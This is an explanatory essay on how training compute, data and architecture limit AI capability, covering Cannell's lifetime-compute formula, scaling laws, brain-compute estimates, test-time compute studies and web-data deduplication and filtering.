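# Compute, data and architecture: what limits how capable a trained AI system can become

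## The three factors and how they are measured

A modern AI system gets most of its abilities from training. A program shows a neural network examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) to reduce the errors, repeating this a great many times. How capable the finished system becomes depends on how much arithmetic training uses, what examples developers supply, and how they design the network and the procedure that adjusts it. Researchers disagree about which of these limits systems the most. The answer matters for forecasting AI progress and for judging how dangerous a system could be if its makers kept most human knowledge away from it.

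In a footnote to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a 2022 essay on building altruistic AI, Jacob Cannell wrote that a trained agent's capabilities are mainly a function of its lifetime effective compute for learning (learning compute multiplied by learning age), the quality and quantity of its training data, and its architectural prior, meaning whatever the network's structure and way of learning favour before any data arrive. Cannell used this to argue that agents raised in a simulated world without modern knowledge would not be especially dangerous. Calling capabilities a "function" of these factors leaves open whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another, and most of the disputes are about this.

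### Compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total over the whole training run. Cannell's "learning compute times learning age" is speed times duration. He gives the example of a human brain that performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^16 operations a second and learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, for a total of some 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, describes a similar method for machines. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed, and the share of peak speed they reach, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs.

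Where a developer publishes the size of a language model and the amount of text it learned from, there is an easier route:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word pieces that software cuts text into for the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To predict the next token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

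Take DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens. But it is a "mixture of experts", a network that switches on only some of its parts for any given token, in this case 49 billion parameters' worth. Only those parameters do any arithmetic, so they are what counts as N:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

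Using all 1.6 trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33. The result matches Cannell's figure for a human upbringing, but the match means little because Cannell's ways of converting brain activity into operations give figures from 10^14 to 10^17 per second.

The formula is good enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations in detail for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1 per cent below the formula's result to 10 per cent above it. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This omission was small when Kaplan and colleagues trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, but it is large for stretches approaching a million. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling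 Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The formula also helps catch mistakes. Cannell puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the formula gives about a tenth of that for the 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues list.

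The DeepSeek figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained separate expert versions for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts and training pushes it towards those that score well. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the experts. All of this counts towards lifetime compute, but 6ND applied to the pretraining text leaves it out. That omission made little difference until leading developers put much of their effort into RL, a shift that Toby Ord describes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. As a result of this shift, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later training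 stages of a smaller model, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis listed under its *AI software progress*.

Learning after release would also count toward a model's learning age. But unlike people, who learn until they die, deployed language models generally stop learning when training ends, so their learning age stops increasing then. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the news publication Transformer in January 2026, explained that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its parameters. DeepSeek lists online learning, in which a system would keep updating as it works, among the paradigms to explore in future.

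Compute spent on answering questions differs from training compute because it changes no parameters. Answering takes about 2N operations per token. Ignoring the extra compute needed for long contexts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to read and write about 99 trillion tokens before answering had used as much arithmetic as pretraining. Developers pay for training once and for answering at every use, a contrast that Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses. RL blurs the distinction a little, because much of its arithmetic goes into producing attempts, just as in answering. It counts as learning because the scores for those attempts are used to update the parameters.

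The distinction matters when comparing models, because extra thinking time raises scores without the model learning anything. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro on reasoning tests when given a larger "thinking budget", but it still scored lower on tests of knowledge.

A laboratory's other computing isn't part of the model's lifetime either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Much of the remainder goes on experiments and generating data, which affect the finished model only indirectly, through better data and better designs.

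### Data

Quantity is the easy part of data to measure, but D counts every token a model processes, including repeats. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, they went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but only about an eighth of their computer code. The compute formula uses the count with repeats, but anyone asking how much there was to learn needs to exclude them.

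Data quality is how much a model learns from each token, and it has no unit. Researchers judge it by training the same network on two datasets of equal size and seeing which version does better. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reported that DeepSeek filtered mass-generated and templated pages out of its web text. Such pages increase D, but a model learns almost nothing from them.

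Coverage is what the data are about. Two collections of the same size and cleanliness can produce very different models if they cover different subjects. Ten trillion tokens of case law, for example, contain little organic chemistry. DeepSeek also sought more multilingual text, more scientific papers and technical reports, and "agentic" data to prepare the model for acting as an agent. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on web pages did somewhat worse on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, by a roughly constant margin, and improved on those as they improved on web pages. This is mildly reassuring about changes of style, but it is little evidence of how models handle subjects that the data leave out altogether. Cannell is concerned with such omissions, since the agents in his proposal would lack even the words for computation and simulation.

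The data for a system that learns by acting are its experiences, which depend partly on its actions. Compute and data are harder to separate for such a system because a developer can use more compute to generate more data.

### The architectural prior

The prior includes the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the learning rule (how errors turn into changes of parameters) and the objective (what counts as an error). DeepSeek-V4 illustrates each. Its attention mechanism stores earlier text in compressed form, which makes very long contexts practical. Its learning rule is Muon, which DeepSeek chose for faster and steadier training. Its objective is to predict the next token and several after it. Even before training starts, choices like these make some things easier for the network to learn than others. For instance, a network that compresses distant text can presumably use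 the gist of an early page more easily than its exact wording.

Elsewhere in the essay Cannell lists the objective separately. Grouping it with the prior is a bookkeeping choice, made because designers fix it in advance. Model size is harder to classify. It is a design decision, and Cannell discusses it alongside architecture, but it also determines how much compute each token requires. Size and shape also have very different effects. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters constant and varied a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, which changed its prediction error by only a few per cent.

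A prior has no natural unit either, so researchers usually measure it in compute saved. If a new design reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the FLOP, the improvement has a compute multiplier of 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines *effective compute* as physical compute times this multiplier, so 10^24 FLOP used with the new design is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP used with the old one.

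Expressing efficiency as a multiplier on compute is convenient but can mislead. The multiplier may change with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network called an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A multiplier is therefore incomplete without a stated scale. Epoch AI also counts better data as an efficiency gain, so "effective compute" can absorb parts of all three factors. Cannell's "effective compute budget" could likewise count the prior twice. Keeping the factors separate requires counting only physical operations as compute and attributing any multiplier to the design or data that produced it.

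### Loss and what it leaves out

Researchers need some measure of the outcome, and for language models the usual one is loss, the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Had it been certain and right, the loss would be zero. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with this formula:

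L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can foresee every word another person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, in a limited number of steps. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fit to their results. Enlarging the model or adding text shrinks only the corresponding term.

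The formula reflects all of Cannell's factors, but only the quantity of data appears explicitly. Compute acts as a constraint, because a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. The prior affects the fitted constants, which may change if the design changes. The constants also reflect the quality and coverage of the data, because a token of spam adds as much to D as a token of a physics textbook. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their earlier formulas depend on how the software splits text into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning.

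Loss matters only as an indicator of ability, however, and the two are loosely related. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) plots scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against loss and fits an S-shaped curve, so the same improvement in loss raises the score by many points in the middle of the curve and by hardly any at either end. Individual tasks can be even less predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale.

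Lourie and colleagues maintain that when the data stay the same, models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. When the data change, the correspondence weakens. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that two series of models trained on very different text scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning at equal compute. It also reports that some published models have the same loss but different abilities. This is partly because loss is a plain average, which gives a comma the same weight as the digit that makes a calculation correct.

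*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives more favourable evidence. Across model sizes and several ways of stretching a dataset, test results fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. However, stretching a dataset is a milder change than replacing it. On the hardest tests, some agreement was also to be expected, because the score measured how well the model predicted the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss.

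Even with the data fixed, the model with the lower loss can turn out worse after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, during pretraining. A version of a one-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.61 did noticeably worse than one with a loss of 2.71 after both were trained further on reasoning problems. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why this can happen. Later training strengthens good answers that the model already produces occasionally, and average loss is a poor guide to how often it produces them.

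Capability varies by task, so a single number can't fully describe it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark results, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

### What "limit" means

Calling a factor "the limit" can mean that it is scarce now or that no amount of the other factors can replace it. A university group with a few dozen chips and the whole public web to train on is short of compute, and a grant would fix that. But if a dataset holds no trace of how a certain coin landed yesterday, no amount of compute or improvement in architecture can recover the result. Most knowledge is less isolated than a coin toss, and a good learner can infer a great deal that it was never told, so it is hard to determine how far the other factors can replace data. Evidence of scarcity does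 not settle this question, because laboratories may be very short of chips this year and still face a firmer limit in their data.

Cannell writes that the capability of a real agent "is completely constrained by its training data", but he means only agents with realistic amounts of compute. He concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime of observations. So in his view compute might replace data, but this would take more compute than any early system could obtain, and its keepers would notice the usage.

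People who put compute first argue that general methods that can use ever more computation work best in the long run. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made this argument in "The Bitter Lesson", which Cannell quotes with approval. People who put data first argue that a system cannot get far beyond what its experience lets it learn, however large it is or however long it trains. Cannell himself makes this argument about individual agents. Others think that today's networks lack a mechanism that more compute and data will not supply. The one they most often name is the ability to keep learning without overwriting what the network already knows.

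## The view that compute sets the level

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI almost entirely from hardware. He estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the trend of falling computer prices to work out when machines would catch up, which by Cannell's account was around 2028. Moravec assumed that once the hardware was cheap enough, people would find programs to make use of it, so his forecast needed no theory of how intelligence works.

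Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) gives a reason to expect compute to set the level of capability. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use far more computation overtook them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, while many researchers had hoped to win by encoding how good players think. Sutton says the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows are search and learning. Because computation gets cheaper every year, a researcher who plans around today's supply will tend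 to choose the wrong method.

This is a claim about which methods do best over decades. It doesn't imply that every program improves with more compute. A method has to be general enough to use the extra compute, and that depends on its design.

### Cannell's formula

In 2022, Cannell turned the idea into a formula that covers brains as well as machines:

performance ≈ P = CT

C is the number of operations a learner performs at each step, and T is the number of steps in its lifetime, so their product, P, is lifetime compute. Cannell claims that ranking brains and neural networks by P gives largely the same order as ranking them by ability, and that no other measure this simple does as well.

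The honey bee shows how he gets his figures. A bee's brain has about 10^9 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Cannell counts 100 operations a second for each, and a bee matures in about ten days, or 10^6 seconds:

10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 needed about 10^12 operations per token. It was trained on 300 billion tokens.

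The human brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, and a signal crosses each about once a second on average, which gives roughly 10^14 events a second. A synapse does work only when a signal arrives, whereas today's chips also carry out the multiplications by zero. Cannell allows a factor of about 100 for this difference, which gives 10^16 operations a second, or 10^25 over 30 years.

An extract from his table follows. Capacity is the amount of information a learner's connections could store, and data is the amount the learner takes in while learning.

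| System | P (operations) | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) | What it can do, in Cannell's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^8 | Roundworm |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 | General robot |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 | Tools, plans, self-recognition |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 | Multi-task language |
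| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^12 | 10^13 | Multi-task language |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 | General intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | 0 | 0 | Entropy |

Cannell attaches two conditions to this view. The learner must be flexible and efficient, and its capacity must be roughly in proportion to its data. A network that is too small can't hold what can be learned from the data, and one that is too large wastes operations. When capacity and data grow together, one number can stand for all three quantities. Operations per step grow with the size of the network and the number of steps grows with the data, so P grows as the product of network size and the amount of data, as in 6ND.

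Cannell argues that competition makes the conditions hold in practice. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution has pushed hard to get the most out of each operation, and the market puts the same pressure on AI developers. In the designs that survive, natural selection or the developers have already fixed the easy problems, so the remaining limit is compute.

He accepts that new algorithms matter, and that GPT-3 is more than a larger version of earlier text-predicting networks. But he thinks a shortage of compute also holds back the discovery of better algorithms, because ideas are easy to come by and testing them at a useful scale takes a great deal of hardware.

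### How far the ranking can be trusted

The formula can't be true as a proportion, because intelligence has no unit. Nobody can check whether a human is 500 times as capable as a raven. We can check whether the formula puts them in the right order, but the result depends a good deal on who does the ranking.

Everyone agrees that people are more intelligent than roundworms, but comparisons between animals and machines are disputed. Cannell placed VPT, a network that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, somewhere between a cat and a raven. He first wrote that it played as well as trained humans. Rohin Shah, an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI systems, objected that this was plainly false, and Cannell narrowed the claim to VPT's ability to craft diamond tools. Shah still rated VPT well below a cat, and suspected that it had memorised common human strategies and wasn't planning much.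 Cannell replied that a cat could hardly learn the long chain of steps needed to make a diamond pickaxe. Shah could point to something a cat did better and Cannell to something VPT did better, but there is no agreed test that both could take.

The animals in the extract also can't show whether compute, capacity or data determines capability, because all three measures put them in the same order. Animals with larger brains usually live longer and take in more data. The language models do separate the measures, since GPT-3 ranks above the raven by compute but below the cat by data. Anyone who thinks GPT-3 was more capable than a raven has some reason to prefer compute, though this again raises the problem of judging capability by eye.

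The match between capacity and data is also looser than Cannell suggests. A cat takes in about as many bits as its brain could store, while a person takes in about ten times what their brain could store, a bee a hundred times and a roundworm a thousand times.

The last row of the table, which Cannell included himself, is the strongest evidence against the simple formula. Until September 2022, the owners of millions of graphics chips earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having the chips guess numbers. Cannell estimates that from 2018 on, those chips could have performed about 5 × 10^28 training operations, enough for 5,000 human upbringings. The chips learned nothing because they had no data and no way of learning. Elsewhere, Cannell says that P is "only a constraint" on capability, which is more defensible than the formula. Compute limits how capable a learner can become, and how close the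 learner gets to that limit depends on its data and design.

The view then rests mainly on Cannell's argument from competition, which is that if developers always gather enough data and find a decent design, compute will be what they run short of. This argument applies much less when someone withholds data on purpose, as Cannell's own proposal for raising agents in a simulated world would do, because competition would not make up for the missing data.

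### Humans and other primates

Anyone who holds that compute sets the level of capability has to explain why only humans build computers. Cannell thinks it unlikely that the reason is a new piece of brain design that evolved in the human line. The main parts of the human brain exist in other mammals and do similar jobs there, and neuroscientists have not found a major new one. Evolution also had little time, and he argues that the few genetic changes that separate early humans from their ancestors could adjust the settings of a primate brain but could hardly build a new kind of brain.

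In Cannell's account, the change was in scale. The human brain is about four times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it learns through an unusually long childhood. At some point our ancestors became clever enough to invent useful things and reliably explain them to relatives. Knowledge then accumulated over generations, which made larger brains and longer childhoods even more useful. Cannell compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction.

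Culture also gives each person far more to learn from. By his estimate, a single human takes in about 10^16 bits by the age of 30, but language gives that person a compressed version of what everyone else has recorded, which he puts at 10^27 bits. An animal can learn only from its own life. This is a persuasive account of why humans became so much more capable than other animals, but half of it is about data. A child with the same brain but no access to other people's knowledge would have the same lifetime compute and presumably achieve far less.

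Whales raise a similar difficulty. The long-finned pilot whale has about 3.7 × 10^10 nerve cells in its cortex, against 1.5 × 10^10 in a human's, and may have more synapses in total. It also matures about 50 per cent faster, which shortens its training time, so its lifetime compute ends up close to ours. Cannell points out that a large brain is a small burden for such a massive animal, so evolution has had less reason to make it efficient. He adds that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. Both points may well be right, but they explain the whale's lower capability by its brain design and its data rather than its compute.

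### The compute of a human upbringing

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely, mainly because nobody knows how much of a nerve cell's activity matters for thinking. In a report on the subject, Joe Carlsmith estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) goes through Carlsmith's inputs and argues for the low end. Byrnes thinks that 10^14 synapses is a better count than 10^15, that most of them carry a signal less than once a second, and that one FLOP per signal is reasonable because a synapse may be doing little more than simple logic. On these figures, 10^14 FLOP per second is more than enough. A reader commented that this holds only for hardware built like a brain, and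 that the same network would need more like 10^17 on graphics chips, which handle scattered connections badly.

Over 10^9 seconds, these figures become lifetime totals of 10^23 and 10^26, with Cannell's 10^25 in between. The date when AI models matched a person's lifetime compute depends heavily on which total is used. GPT-3's training compute had passed the lowest total by 2020, but no model that Epoch AI lists reached the highest before 2025.

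Ajeya Cotra used a figure of this kind in a 2020 draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimate, which she called the lifetime anchor, starts from 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly Carlsmith's median, and 30 years of learning, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, reasoning that human engineering tends to be less efficient than nature's, which brings the middle of the range to 10^27 FLOP. She gave this approach a weight of only 5 per cent in her forecast.

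According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021), Cotra had two main reasons for giving the lifetime anchor a low weight. The first was that existing networks seemed to need much more training than the anchor implied. The second was that if 10^24 FLOP were enough to produce transformative AI, some rich company should already have done it. That much compute cost only about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had by then used 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft.

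Byrnes replied that a company can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. If brains learn in a fundamentally different way from today's networks, the absence of human-level AI in 2019 shows only that the algorithm was missing. This reply keeps the anchor viable, but it makes the algorithm the main limit and compute a minor one.

Byrnes's objection to the factor of 1,000 doesn't depend on that assumption. Simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would take perhaps 200 kilowatts on existing chips, while a real brain runs on about 20 watts. The estimate therefore already includes a ten-thousandfold penalty for human engineering, and adding another thousandfold counts the same weakness twice. Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly,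 engineers who understood what the brain's circuits compute could program that computation directly, without simulating nerve cells.

Cannell argued that Cotra's report overestimated the compute required. The methods it weighted more heavily gave estimates of 10^30 FLOP or more, partly because they assumed that a learner must often wait a long time to find out whether it did well. Cannell argued that the same methods, applied to animals, would have predicted that machines in 2022 were far from matching a monkey's vision, when in his view they had about matched it.

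### Today's training runs

Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute and concluded that AI would become roughly as capable as humans between 2026 and 2032. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at 75 per cent.

AI training runs have already passed Cannell's figure for a human upbringing, 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and by about mid-2025 it had identified 33 models at or above 10^25. It also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is fifty times Cannell's figure and, before any allowance for better algorithms since 2020, half of Cotra's 10^27.

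Cannell was right about the price as well. He expected Nvidia's Hopper chips to deliver 10^25 operations in under 1,000 chip-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on such chips and cost $490 million, though it warns that it had to rely on vague public statements from xAI. At the same rate, 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total, would take about 560 chip-years and cost $10 million.

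If lifetime compute alone determined capability, GPT-4 should have been about as capable as an educated adult, and it wasn't. This is consistent with Cannell's view, since he expected hardware to reach parity first and software to catch up a little later. But something other than compute must account for the delay.

The systems of late 2026 are much closer, though their abilities are very uneven. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Few human programmers could do that at any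 price. Yet in November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to a summary in its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark results. Cannell's window has six years left, and his dates look reasonable on this evidence.

His ranking fits the leading models less well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

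In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper who now works at Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that compute was a poorer guide to capability than outsiders assumed, according to IT Home's *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP*. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, some models near the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 4 the year before, which fits poorly with a strict reading of P = CT.

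Jared Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, using an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's index to measure capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149, according to IT Home's *Anthropic responds to OpenAI's call for an "AI speed limit"*. Kaplan explains this by saying that large-scale reinforcement learning raises capability without changing pretraining loss. The comparison is evidence against ranking models by their pretraining. But because reinforcement learning also uses compute, the comparison can't show whether o3 had more or less lifetime compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the totals, and Epoch AI did not try to estimate o3's.

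The broad pattern holds despite these cases. A model with a thousandth of today's compute would be far behind, and no method has yet produced a system that can write software using only as many operations as a bee's brain. Cannell claimed only to place systems to within about a factor of ten. Most leading models are now within a factor of ten or a hundred of each other in compute, and over that range differences in method can easily outweigh differences in compute.

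### Compute at the time of use

Lifetime compute leaves out the arithmetic that a finished model does while working on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this arithmetic matters in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Its researchers gave models progressively larger token allowances and recorded how their success changed. An agent can use a larger allowance for one long attempt, exploring and correcting mistakes, or for several shorter attempts in the hope that one succeeds.

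Raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. On AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

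Longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 hacking and 211 software tasks, the minimum number of tokens any model used to succeed rose as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because this pattern holds even for the successes that used the fewest tokens, waste can't fully explain the increase. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and so makes models look less capable than they are.

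A larger token budget can greatly raise a model's measured ability. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model has at least an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 50 million tokens take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or around a two-millionth of its pretraining compute, ignoring the extra compute that long contexts require. A developer who judges a model by its training compute, or by a short test, can therefore miss a sevenfold difference in task length that a customer could buy cheaply.

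This is good evidence that compute matters, but thinking longer isn't a route to capability separate from training. Newer models gained more than older ones from the same extra tokens, so the value of thinking longer depends on what the model learned in training. It also depends on the task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token allowance. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Running code gives an agent information about the problem that it could not have got by thinking for longer.

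## The view that data set the level

People who put data first think that compute only lets a network absorb what its examples contain. James Betker stated this view bluntly in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker noticed that networks of quite different designs produced the same images if they had the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training. They also learned patterns in the dataset that nobody had set out to teach, such as which photos people tend to take. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets.

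The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect this. Suppose that in a large body of text, a certain phrase is followed by "mat" 60 per cent of the time and "sofa" 40 per cent. A network of any architecture gets the lowest average loss by predicting exactly those probabilities, so training pushes every design towards the same answer. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the terms for model size and data shrink towards zero as both grow, which leaves only E, a property of the text. But this argument covers only text like the training data. Two networks could match that text equally well and still give different answers to unfamiliar questions.

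In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether different architectures converge when trained on the same data, using over 6,000 snapshots of models taken during training. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even when some were transformers and others used Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, while changing model size or training settings made little or no difference. This is good evidence for convergence, although the models they trained themselves had only about 400 million parameters. The study also compares models at equal loss, so it can't show how much compute each design needs to reach that loss.

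In August 2025, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, used the same idea to explain recent progress. He thinks better data accounts for a large part of the improvement that compute can't explain, which forecasters usually attribute to "algorithmic progress". For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that. Millidge says his view is a judgement from experience, and suggests checking it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

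### What makes data better

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of the work is discarding pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan built a dataset from twelve years of the archive. Deleting exact copies reduced the initial 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Near copies are harder to find than exact ones. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual web dataset, uses a common method called MinHash. Software applies 112 scrambling functions to every run of five consecutive words in a document. Each function turns each run into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number for a given function equals the proportion of their runs that they share. The software sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of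 eight and treats two documents as near copies if all eight numbers match in any group. This catches about 77 per cent of pairs that share three quarters of their runs, but only 5 per cent of pairs that share half.

Removing copies helps because a page that appears a thousand times uses as much compute as a thousand different pages of the same length, but the network learns little from it beyond its exact wording. *FineWeb2* compared models trained on 350 billion tokens with and without near copies, and found that removing them generally improved results, though by very different amounts in different languages.

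MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in their details, such as salary calculators for each American state. To find these, Li and colleagues converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for close matches. Different technical pages on the same subject can look like copies because they share so much vocabulary, so the software deleted a document only if it closely matched several others. MinHash had cut the collection from 23.3 billion documents to 8 billion, and this step cut it to 6.4 billion.

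Filtering removes pages that are unique but not worth learning from. Simple rules come first, but they can discard useful pages. One common rule drops pages with too few letters, which removes garbled text but also pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues found that the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while their looser version kept 34.2 billion. A trained classifier then scores the content. In one recipe that *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes, a language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, and a model that needs much less compute learns to predict those ratings and ranks the rest. A classifier also narrows the data to whatever its designers value. FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset selected for educational value, draws 48 per cent of its documents from its three largest subject areas, compared with 26.5 per cent for CuraWeb.

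Developers also choose the mixture, meaning how often each kind of document appears in training. Li and colleagues scored documents on the value of their content and how much they differed from the rest, then sampled high-scoring documents more often. This gives rare but useful subjects a larger share of training than they have on the web.

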